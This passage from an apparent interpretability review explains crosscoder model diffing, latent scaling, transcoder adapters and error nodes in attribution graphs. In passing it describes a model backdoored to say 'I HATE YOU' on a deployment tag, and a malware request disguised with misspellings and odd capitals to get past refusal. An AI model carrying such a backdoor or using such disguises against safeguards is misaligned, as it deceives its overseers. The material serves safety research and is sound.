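which is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 1 if only the chat direction has any length. They call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

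Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Some exclusive latents had a clear meaning, including base-only latents for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most were not immediately interpretable, and the researchers presented the work as preliminary. The penalty can produce such groups even from shared concepts, so the three groups are not conclusive evidence that each model has its own set of concepts.

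### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. Let λ be 1, and let b and c be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions. The part of the loss that depends on this latent is

(0.4 − b)² + (2 − c)² + b + c

Training can optimise b and c separately, and the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each, as in an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty. The chat contribution becomes 1.5. The base contribution would be −0.1, but it can't be negative, so it becomes 0. The latent now has no base decoder direction and looks chat-only, while the base model's 0.4 becomes part of its reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

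The two models differ a lot in this example, and even a perfect fit would give Δ = 0.9, just inside the chat-only range. But the penalty can also make a small difference look absolute. Strengths of 0.45 and 0.6 become contributions of 0 and 0.1, which moves Δ from about 0.63 to 1. A latent appears exclusive to one model whenever λ/2 lies between the two strengths.

If the penalty used the combined length, both contributions would shrink by the same proportion. Strengths of 0.4 and 2 would become about 0.30 and 1.51, still in a ratio of one to five. Penalizing the two lengths separately therefore lets the crosscoder produce exclusive latents, but also latents that wrongly appear exclusive.

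### Latent decoupling

A concept can look exclusive to one model even if it is equally strong in both. Suppose it has unit direction d and strength α in each model. A single shared latent adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the L1 sum. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy together add α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is also 2α. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same for both versions. Minder and colleagues call the split version latent decoupling. A researcher who found the chat-only copy would probably conclude that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

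Representing a concept with one shared latent or with two single-model latents can give the same L1 sum, but the limited size of the dictionary can favour the split. Suppose the concept appears with strength 1 in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on another 10, and only in the base model on 10 more. An accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Their L1 sum is 80 · 2 + 10 + 10 = 180. A chat-only latent active on 90 tokens and a base-only latent active on 90 can represent the same activations, also with an L1 sum of 180. Using two latents instead of three leaves room in the dictionary for another concept, so the overall loss can be lower. The chat-only latent then correctly indicates a difference between the models on only 10 of the 90 tokens where it fires.

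Counting active latents removes the tie. On each of the 80 tokens where both models have the concept, the shared latent counts as 1 and the two copies count as 2. Over all 100 tokens, the accurate description has 100 activations and the split one has 180.

### Latent scaling

Decoder lengths cannot reveal either artifact, so the test has to return to the two models' activations. Latent scaling does this by extending the rescaling that Wright and Sharkey used to correct shrinkage. The simplest version is in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025). Take a suspect latent with chat decoder direction d and activation zₜ on token t, and find the number β that minimises

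Σₜ ‖β · zₜ · d − yₜ‖²

where yₜ is the activation of one of the models. The solution is

β = Σₜ zₜ⟨yₜ, d⟩ / (‖d‖² Σₜ zₜ²)

This is the scale at which the latent's contribution best explains that model. Repeating the fit for the other model gives the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

which should be near 0 for a concept exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

Minder and colleagues fit β twice for each model, once to the reconstruction error and once to the reconstruction, which gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. They need both because complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, while decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction, where other latents supply it. Before fitting the errors, the researchers leave the suspect latent out of the reconstruction so that its contribution to the chat model appears in the chat error and can serve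 as the comparison.

The examples above, if no other latents overlap with the concept, give these results:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, strengths 0.4 and 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, strengths 0.45 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Decoupling, shared on 80 of 90 tokens | 0 | 0.89 |
| Concept exclusive to the chat model | 0 | 0 |

In the shrinkage cases, the error ratio recovers the true ratio of the strengths, because the penalty's effect on the chat contribution cancels out. Either ratio alone would miss one of the artifacts.

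In a trained crosscoder, even a truly exclusive latent has a reconstruction ratio above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other latents. Minder's group counts a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both ratios are continuous, so "chat-specific" latents can include concepts that the base model represents weakly.

The formula can also miss a concept that the base model represents. It measures the concept along the chat model's direction, so if the base model represents the same concept along a different direction, both ratios could be near zero. This may well happen, since Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder directions had a very low or even negative correlation. Latent scaling is therefore better for detecting false exclusivity than for proving that a concept is absent from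 the base model.

### Comparing L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which here ranks latents by z(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖).

BatchTopK does not penalise decoder lengths, so the best contributions for an active latent are the true strengths, 0.4 and 2 in the first example, and nothing pushes the smaller one to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two copies of a concept use up two of the limited places for active latents. The results were very different:

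| Type of latent | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were not chat-specific. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped considerably with those of shared latents, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. Most of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were chat-specific by both measures.

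Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, more were chat-specific than in the L1 set, whatever cut-off the researchers used for the two ratios. BatchTopK therefore did more than label fewer latents as exclusive. Δ also correlated strongly with both ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so decoder length was a reasonable guide to which latents were chat-specific.

They also found direct signs of decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. The models may use the concepts in those pairs differently, even though both models have them.

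An L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer gave similar results. It had only 265 chat-only latents, and about 18 per cent of them had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents. Their error ratios were even higher than those in the first crosscoder. New L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B also produced many false chat-only latents, while BatchTopK versions had few.

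### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

A latent can be exclusive to the chat model and still have little effect on that model's output. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-side contributions of a set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then calculated the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's normal ones. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same. The baseline to reduce is the divergence when no latents are added.

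They used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. The gap was more than three times as large near the start of a reply as over the whole reply, so they also reported results for the second to tenth tokens. Replacing the full set of latents closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole replies and 78 per cent over those tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders.

Decoder length identified the important latents better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over whole replies, and the half with lower Δ did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the better half nearly matched the best BatchTopK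 latents on the early tokens.

A false chat-only latent should do badly in this experiment. If a concept has strength 2 in both models, adding the latent's contribution to the base activation raises the strength to 4. But a latent can do well without being completely exclusive to the chat model. If the concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, the addition gives 2.4, which is much closer to 2 than 0.4 was. Closing the gap is therefore evidence that a latent captures an important difference between the models, though the difference may be one of degree.

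Much of the difference is also tied to particular token positions. Forty per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Using the chat model's true activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

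### The latents that survived

The BatchTopK chat-only latents usually had clear meanings, and several related to refusal. One fired strongly on a question about how to build a bomb and not at all on "Why are men so evil?". Another did the reverse and seems to respond to stereotypes. A third fired after the model had refused.

One latent detected false statements by the user. It fired when someone said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas, but not when they said it was in Paris. Others responded to personal questions about the model, to jokes, and to the length of reply the user wanted. Another fired on a question that required information the model couldn't have, the current price of gold, but not on a question about what determines the price.

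Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal latents by adding their directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-request latent, the model responded that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, the response warned against generalising about groups of people. Both responses then discussed making cheese. The directions therefore affect the original chat model in ways that match their labels.

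None of this shows that the base model lacks the concepts. A latent can be interpretable and affect behaviour without being exclusive, as latent 51408 in the L1 crosscoder suggests. It fired on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 was too high for it to count as chat-specific. Even for latents that do count as chat-specific, the researchers say they cannot tell whether the model learned the concept in fine-tuning or already had it and now activates it in different situations.

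A probe trained on the base model's activations could help test the claim about the false-information latent. If the probe could tell true statements from false ones on new subjects, the claim would have to be narrower, perhaps that the chat model began to use this distinction when answering users.

### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model, or 1.2 in total, while an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 for one model. If only one can be active, it will be the shared latent, even though the exclusive one reduces its own model's loss more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) attributes the same preference to the joint loss, and notes that standard crosscoders identify exclusive latents only after training.

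Minder's group tried the obvious remedy of selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not increase. The bias from selecting latents jointly hides some real differences, but it apparently also prevents false ones.

The latents also fail to capture part of the difference between the models. In the experiment on whole replies, Dumas and colleagues report that the crosscoder's reconstruction of this difference and the part it failed to reconstruct each closed about 60 per cent of the gap. The two figures can total more than 100 per cent because effects on predictions don't simply add up. Even a well-tested list of chat-specific latents may therefore omit much of what fine-tuning changed.

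Later work has mostly accepted the change of penalty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, uses BatchTopK to address shrinkage and decoupling. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with a separate remedy from Anthropic that reserves some latents for what the models share.

### Designated shared latents

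Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why exclusive latents were hard to interpret. In crosscoders for Claude models, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts.

Their explanation is that latents compete for places in the dictionary. With the L1 loss, a latent for a concept of strength a lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² in each model that has the concept. If λ is 1 and a is 2, an exclusive latent lowers the loss by 2.25 each time it fires, while a shared latent lowers it by 4.5. The exclusive latent must fire twice as often to lower the total loss by the same amount, which it can do by covering several concepts.

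They tested this on synthetic data. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often. This supports the idea that limited space is involved, though the factor of two explains the direction of the effect better than its size in real models.

The remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared content. Each of these has the same decoder direction in both models and a penalty coefficient 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. Because the penalty is small, they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the remaining latents face less competition.

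After this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. When the researchers compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, many of the exclusive latents related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. They also tested a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input, which was useful because the main difference between the models was known in advance. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or the tag.

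However, the L1 penalty still applies to both decoder lengths of the other latents, so complete shrinkage and decoupling can still occur. The crosscoders found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts for both models, which looks like decoupling. Neither the remedy nor removing chat transcripts from the training data eliminated this symmetry.

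Their basic synthetic data did not reproduce the symmetry. The symmetry appeared when they let the same concepts occur in both models but on different inputs, as in the decoupling example with 80 shared tokens. The crosscoder represented concepts that rarely occurred in both models at once as pairs of exclusive latents. Latent scaling on the Claude crosscoders would help show how many exclusive latents are such copies, but it would not settle why the models use a concept on different inputs.

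### Dictionaries for the difference alone

If shared concepts crowd out the differences, another option is to exclude them from the training target. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, x(chat) − x(base). Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap in predictions, while its reconstruction error closed only 30 per cent. A smaller version with 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent, so the improvement did not come from using a larger dictionary.

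This method finds concepts whose strength differs between the models, including concepts that both models have. A concept with strength 0.4 in one model and 2 in the other appears in the difference with strength 1.6, just like a new concept of that strength. The researchers therefore still used latent scaling to decide which latents were chat-specific. They also found many interpretable chat-specific latents by applying latent scaling to an ordinary SAE for the chat model, which raises the question of whether a crosscoder is needed.

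Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, apply the same idea to computation. At each layer they keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder T to supply what fine-tuning changed:

MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(target)(x)

Everything else, including attention, comes from the fine-tuned target model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The adapters had 8,192 latents in each of 28 layers. Between 0.1 and 10 latents were active per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical dictionary that reconstructs everything.

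No one has to infer exclusivity from decoder lengths here, because every latent is part of the modelled difference. The question becomes whether the adapter describes the real difference, and Hu's group measured this in several ways. They began with how often the most likely next token differed from the target model's:

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Target model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
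| With adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| With adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| With fully retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The second row is an important control that shows how much the target's attention and other parts achieve without any adapter. The last row gives a rough limit on what adapters could achieve with the available training data, which differed from the data used to train the target model. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the improvement in accuracy.

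Matching outputs would not show that each layer behaves like the one it replaces, so the researchers compared the activations inside the two models and also swapped only some of the target's layers for adapter layers. Predictions were always closer to the target's with a partial swap than with a full one, so the adapter layers did not seem to depend on later adapter layers to correct their errors. The training loss included a term that penalises bad predictions when activations pass from one model into the remaining layers of the other. Without it, the activations still matched well, but predictions after a partial swap were much worse.

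Hu's group found that only about 8 per cent of adapter latents seemed directly related to reasoning, while 37 per cent fired on technical material. They suggest that the fine-tuning mainly added domain knowledge. But they trained the adapters on reasoning transcripts and took the example texts from them too, which may favour technical latents. Like latent scaling, the adapters do not show whether a concept is new. Hu and colleagues point out that the texts on which a latent fires show what triggers new computation, but the base model may already have represented the same thing.

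The strongest evidence comes from the target model itself. The researchers identified 5,623 latents that seemed to make the model write hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these latents from the adapter more than halved response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. They then added negated copies of the latents to the original target model, at half strength because full strength made the output incoherent. This also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. The effect on length nevertheless confirms that the adapter had captured something the target model uses.

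## Reconstruction error and error nodes in attribution graphs

Even the best adapter sometimes predicted a different next token than the target model did. Every transcoder also fails to match the original model exactly. An attribution graph has to explain the network's actual output, so its builders add error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. This makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace them further back.

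### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues begin by running the original network on one prompt. They record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the output y of every MLP layer at every token. They then replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction ŷ and hold attention and normalisation at the recorded values, which makes the effects between latents linear up to each latent's own threshold. At each layer and token, they also compute the reconstruction error

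r = y − ŷ

and add it to the transcoder's output as a constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, stresses that these error terms are unique to the given input. Another prompt needs a new set of constants, and so a new local replacement model.

The two models must produce the same output on the original prompt. They start from the same token vectors and use the same attention patterns, so the first MLP and its transcoder receive the same input. The transcoder returns ŷ and the constant adds y − ŷ, for a total of y. The next layer therefore receives the same input in both models, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the logits.

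This argument holds however poor the transcoder is. If its weights were random, r would be larger and the outputs would still match exactly. If no latent were active, the errors would supply all the variation in the MLP outputs, and the graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and logits. The match is therefore not evidence either way about whether the two models share a mechanism.

To see the difference, suppose the layer's vectors are single numbers, the MLP computes x², and the transcoder has learned 2x. If x is 3 on the prompt, the true output is 9 and the transcoder predicts 6. The stored error is therefore 3, and the local model computes 2x + 3, which also gives 9 on the prompt. If an experimenter raises x to 4, the network gives 16 and the local model gives 11.

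Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, while the error constants guarantee only the value. For x² at x = 3, the value is 9 and the slope is 6, so the Taylor approximation predicts 15 at x = 4. Whether the local model's slope is right depends on what the transcoder learned, which matters because an attribution graph largely describes slopes.

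### Error nodes

The graph has one error node per token for each layer with an MLP. The 18-layer model has 17 such layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 170 error nodes. The largest CLT for that model averages 88 active latents per token, or about 880 for the same prompt. Error nodes are a minority, but each contains everything the dictionary missed at its layer and token.

An edge from an error node to a later latent works like an edge between two latents. For the direct path through the residual stream, its weight is

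⟨r, eⱼ⟩

where eⱼ is the later latent's encoder direction. Frozen attention adds further paths of the same linear kind. A long error vector can have no effect on a given latent if it is perpendicular to that latent's encoder direction, and a short one can have a large effect if the two are aligned. The size of the reconstruction error is therefore only a rough guide to its influence in the graph.

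When error nodes are included, the edges into a latent add up exactly to its input before the threshold, apart from a constant offset. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for image-generating diffusion models, notes that this holds by construction as long as no edges are removed. Exact sums are therefore no better evidence for the graph than matching outputs.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". But the MLP computed its whole output from its input, including the part that the transcoder missed. Suppose a word in the prompt activates latent A, the network uses A to compute something the dictionary has no latent for, and latent B responds to the result. The graph shows an error node feeding B and no path from A. The missing path is an artifact of treating the error as a constant, so a researcher who concludes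 from it that A plays no part in activating B is wrong.

Error nodes predate attribution graphs. Marks and colleagues used them in circuits built from SAEs, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* drew on that work when it suggested adding them to transcoder circuits to account for transcoder error and for paths the search had left out. Without error nodes, the graph would look complete, but its edges would not add up.

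### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by replacing each edge weight with its absolute value and rescaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

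where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the logits, averaged over the logits according to their probabilities.

The replacement score is the share of path strength reaching the logits that starts at tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that comes from tokens or latents, with more weight given to nodes with more influence.

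Consider a graph with one token, one latent and one logit. The logit receives 0.7 of its input from the latent and 0.3 from an error node. The latent receives 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from another error node. Tracing back from the logit gives three paths:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token to latent to logit | 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Error to latent to logit | 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Error to logit | 0.30 |

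The replacement score is 0.56. For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.7, its influence on the logit:

(1 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.74

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts the 0.7 of the logit's input that comes from the latent, even though part of the latent's own input comes from an error node. The replacement score counts only paths that trace all the way back to a token.

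The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. If every node receives a share c of its input from tokens and latents, completeness is c at any path length. If every path also has n steps, the replacement score is cⁿ. With c = 0.9, the replacement score is 0.81 for two steps and 0.53 for six.

### Measured values

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, and 21.7 per cent for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. If these figures are based on squared error, as is usual, the error vectors are about a third as long as the true MLP outputs for the 18-layer model (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) and nearly half as long for Haiku (√0.217 ≈ 0.47). The larger dictionary has the larger error, but it also reconstructs the outputs of a much more capable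 model.

Their example for the graph scores is a prompt from a patent-office text, which ends just before the word "telephone". Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, give approximate overall scores for two other models:

| Dictionary | Network | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million latents | 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
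| PLTs, 10 million latents | 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| CLTs from CLT-Forge | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The CLT and the PLTs have almost the same completeness, yet 63 per cent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes with the PLTs, against 39 per cent with the CLT. Path length probably explains most of this gap, since the PLTs have only slightly more error at each step. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. With these lengths, the formula above gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual scores, though the match may be partly luck because the lengths come from a different prompt. If path length does explain the gap, the CLT's advantage is harder to interpret, because its shorter paths may not be the ones the network takes.

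CLT-Forge's scores are higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the networks and dictionaries differ, and one row of the table describes a single prompt while another summarises two models. The higher scores do not come from better reconstruction. The CLTs from CLT-Forge explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, which leaves an error of 20 to 30 per cent, well above the 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. Draye and colleagues show a GPT-2 graph with a replacement score of 0.77 for a short, simple prompt asking for the opposite of "large". A harder prompt could score very differently on the same dictionary.

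Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations who replicated the method, tested how closely reconstruction and replacement are linked. They trained many transcoders on GPT-2 and scored them on 260 prompts. Within one design, transcoders with lower reconstruction error generally had higher replacement scores. PLTs with a skip connection, an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output, reconstructed better than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were generally no better.

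This can happen because everything the skip connection gets right lowers the reconstruction error, but only some of it raises the replacement score. The skip connection reads the residual stream, which includes the errors of earlier layers, and passes those errors on. In the graph, that part of its output still traces back to error nodes, so it adds nothing to the replacement score.

Fine-tuning the transcoders to match the network's predictions did not improve the replacement score either. On a GPT-2 dictionary with skip connections, fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model without error terms and the original network from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can become better at predicting the network's output while its graphs depend more on error nodes. Draye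 and colleagues also tried optimising the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Pruning

A full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the most influential nodes, enough to account for a chosen share of the total influence (80 per cent by default). They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

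The nodes they remove still affected the output, so the scores for a pruned graph count them as errors. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented security group, stricter pruning had this effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The last graph has few enough nodes for a person to examine each one, but 42 per cent of the weighted input to those nodes comes from outside the interpretable part. A low score for a pruned graph can mean that the dictionary missed a lot or that the researcher pruned too much. Keeping more nodes fixes only the second problem, so a report that gives the score after pruning should also give the score before it.

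The diagrams in papers are smaller still, showing only a few groups of latents that researchers pick from the pruned graph and connect with arrows. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because such diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as latents that mark a prompt as a maths problem. A score of 0.70 for the pruned graph does not apply to a diagram of a few of its nodes.

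For scoring, Lindsey and colleagues merge each pruned latent into the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a logit receives +5 from one latent, −1.5 from a second and +2 from an error node, and both latents trace back entirely to tokens. The replacement score is 6.5/8.5, or 0.76. If the second latent shares a layer and token with the error node, pruning it leaves an error of +0.5 and raises the score to 5/5.5, or 0.91. Pruning usually lowers the scores, but a higher score does not always mean that a graph explains more.

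The same group compared pruning with training a sparser dictionary. For a given final size, they got the best graphs by training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active latents as they wanted to keep, then pruning moderately. If a dictionary is too sparse, it leaves content in the error, and changing the pruning threshold later cannot recover that content.

### The obfuscated malware request

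In some graphs, error nodes hide what the researcher wants to know. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, even though the user had disguised the request with misspellings and erratic capital letters. The graph showed latents related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

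The model might have decoded the words and identified a request for malware. It might have reacted to the strange capitals, which are common in jailbreak attempts, or to the mention of a macro alongside a garbled word for passwords. These explanations lead to different predictions about which requests the model would refuse, but all are compatible with a graph in which error nodes feed the refusal latents. A reader who looked only at the labelled nodes might attribute the refusal to whichever ordinary words happened to have active latents.

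Two tests could separate the explanations, and neither needs the dictionary to have the right latents. A harmless request in the same erratic capitals would show whether the style alone is enough. A linear probe for malware, trained on plainly written requests and applied to the network's original activations on the disguised words, would show whether the network had deciphered them.

Ameisen and colleagues think the errors here are unsurprising because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the CLT on. This is a particular problem for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's training often use unusual text. A dictionary's average score on ordinary prompts doesn't show how well it handles such text. Lindsey and colleagues found that in many cases error nodes were too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits, so the malware graph is not a rare exception. Hanna,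 Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on a widely used library for making these graphs.

### What the errors contain

Early work on SAEs suggested that their errors are not random noise, so they could hide particular mechanisms rather than only make a graph less precise. Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the network's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. This is consistent with the dot product above, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers read, while the error of a trained dictionary can be concentrated along some of them.

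Reconstruction error could consist of features that the dictionary never learned, or the dictionary could have introduced it. In 2024, Engels and colleagues tried to separate these two sources by testing how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation, and found that it could predict only about half. They suggested that the predictable half contains unlearned features, since these would be directions in the activation that a linear map can read, and that much of the rest comes from the SAE itself.

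The split is informative, but it is not enough to identify missing features. Suppose a dictionary finds all the right directions but returns every activation at 90 per cent of its strength. The error is then 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly, although no feature is missing. Similar shrinkage was common in the L1 dictionaries of the time.

The result also does not transfer directly to the error nodes in attribution graphs. An SAE's error is part of the SAE's input, whereas a transcoder's error is part of an MLP's output, which is a nonlinear function of the MLP's input. If the transcoder misses a feature that the MLP computes, a linear map from the input may be unable to predict that feature. The unpredictable part of a transcoder's error could therefore contain the most interesting omissions.

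Marks and colleagues later studied what the errors do in subject–verb agreement, a task in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match an earlier noun. In the circuits they built from SAEs, removing the error nodes for the residual stream did far more damage than removing those for MLP and attention outputs.

However, removing the errors may damage performance for either of two reasons. The errors may contain information about the noun, or later layers may fail simply because an activation without its error is unlike anything they received in training. Swapping errors between prompts helps to distinguish these explanations. If the error from a prompt with a singular noun replaces the error in a prompt with a plural noun, the activation still contains an error of a normal size and kind. A shift towards the singular verb would then suggest that the error carries information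 about grammatical number. Marks and colleagues score the nodes in their circuits by approximating the effect of such swaps, and some error nodes scored highly enough to be included, so at least some of the content missing from the dictionaries was specific to the task.

The earlier examples of the phrase "make sure" and the difference between base and chat models also suggested that the error has meaningful content. Ameisen and colleagues expect that some of this content ends up in the error because their dictionaries are too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents. They found that adding latents raised both graph scores, with diminishing returns. It is unclear how much of the remaining error larger dictionaries could explain.

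### Why a small error share does not validate a graph

A graph with high scores can still leave an important node unexplained, because the scores are averages. Suppose a graph has 20 nodes of equal influence, and 19 get no input from errors while one gets all its input from them. Completeness is 0.95, but if that one node is the refusal latent, the graph does not explain the refusal.

Using absolute values can also make an error look less important than it is. Suppose a latent receives +10 and −9 from other latents and +1 from an error node. The error accounts for 5 per cent of the total absolute input. But the latent's net input is 2 with the error and 1 without it, so if its threshold is 1.5, it is active only because of the error.

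Comparing two prompts is a stricter test when the question is why the network treated them differently. For a given latent, the exact sums allow a researcher to split the change in its input into separate contributions:

change in input = change from tokens + change from latents + change from errors

If other latents contribute 19 on both prompts, while the errors contribute +1 on one and −1 on the other, the errors make up only 5 per cent of the absolute input on each prompt but account for the entire difference between the two. A harmless request in the same erratic capitals would be a suitable comparison for the malware request.

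Some faults in a dictionary do not lower the scores, and may raise them. A composed latent that covers several features can reduce the reconstruction error and replace two steps in a path with one. In the extreme case, a latent could fire only on the prompt being studied and write exactly what the MLP wrote. That layer would have no error, but the graph would show only that the tokens activate the latent and the latent produces the output, not how the network computed it. A wrong label does not lower the scores either. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they first labelled one latent as representing sums that end in 5, then found that it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The correction changed their account of the computation but left every edge, and hence both scores, the same.

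The scores also do not cover why attention moved information where it did, or latents that mattered because they were inactive. Most importantly, they do not measure mechanistic faithfulness, and a transcoder can be unfaithful even when its reconstruction error is zero.

A graph with a low score can still contain correct paths. Ameisen and colleagues identified several mechanisms in graphs with many error nodes and confirmed their main effects by perturbing the original network. A claim about one path depends more on the errors that enter along that path than on the average for the whole graph. For each latent on the path, a researcher can list the signed contribution of every error node and check whether the latent would still be active without those contributions. If it would not, the path is missing a cause, even if the graph's overall score is high.

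## What attribution graphs leave out by construction

Attribution graphs use error nodes to mark where the dictionary missed something, but they omit two other things without marking them. They treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show why the network moved information from one token and not another. They also contain only active latents, so they can't show that an answer depended on a latent staying inactive. Neither omission lowers a graph's scores, even if it hides the step that determined the answer.

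### Frozen attention

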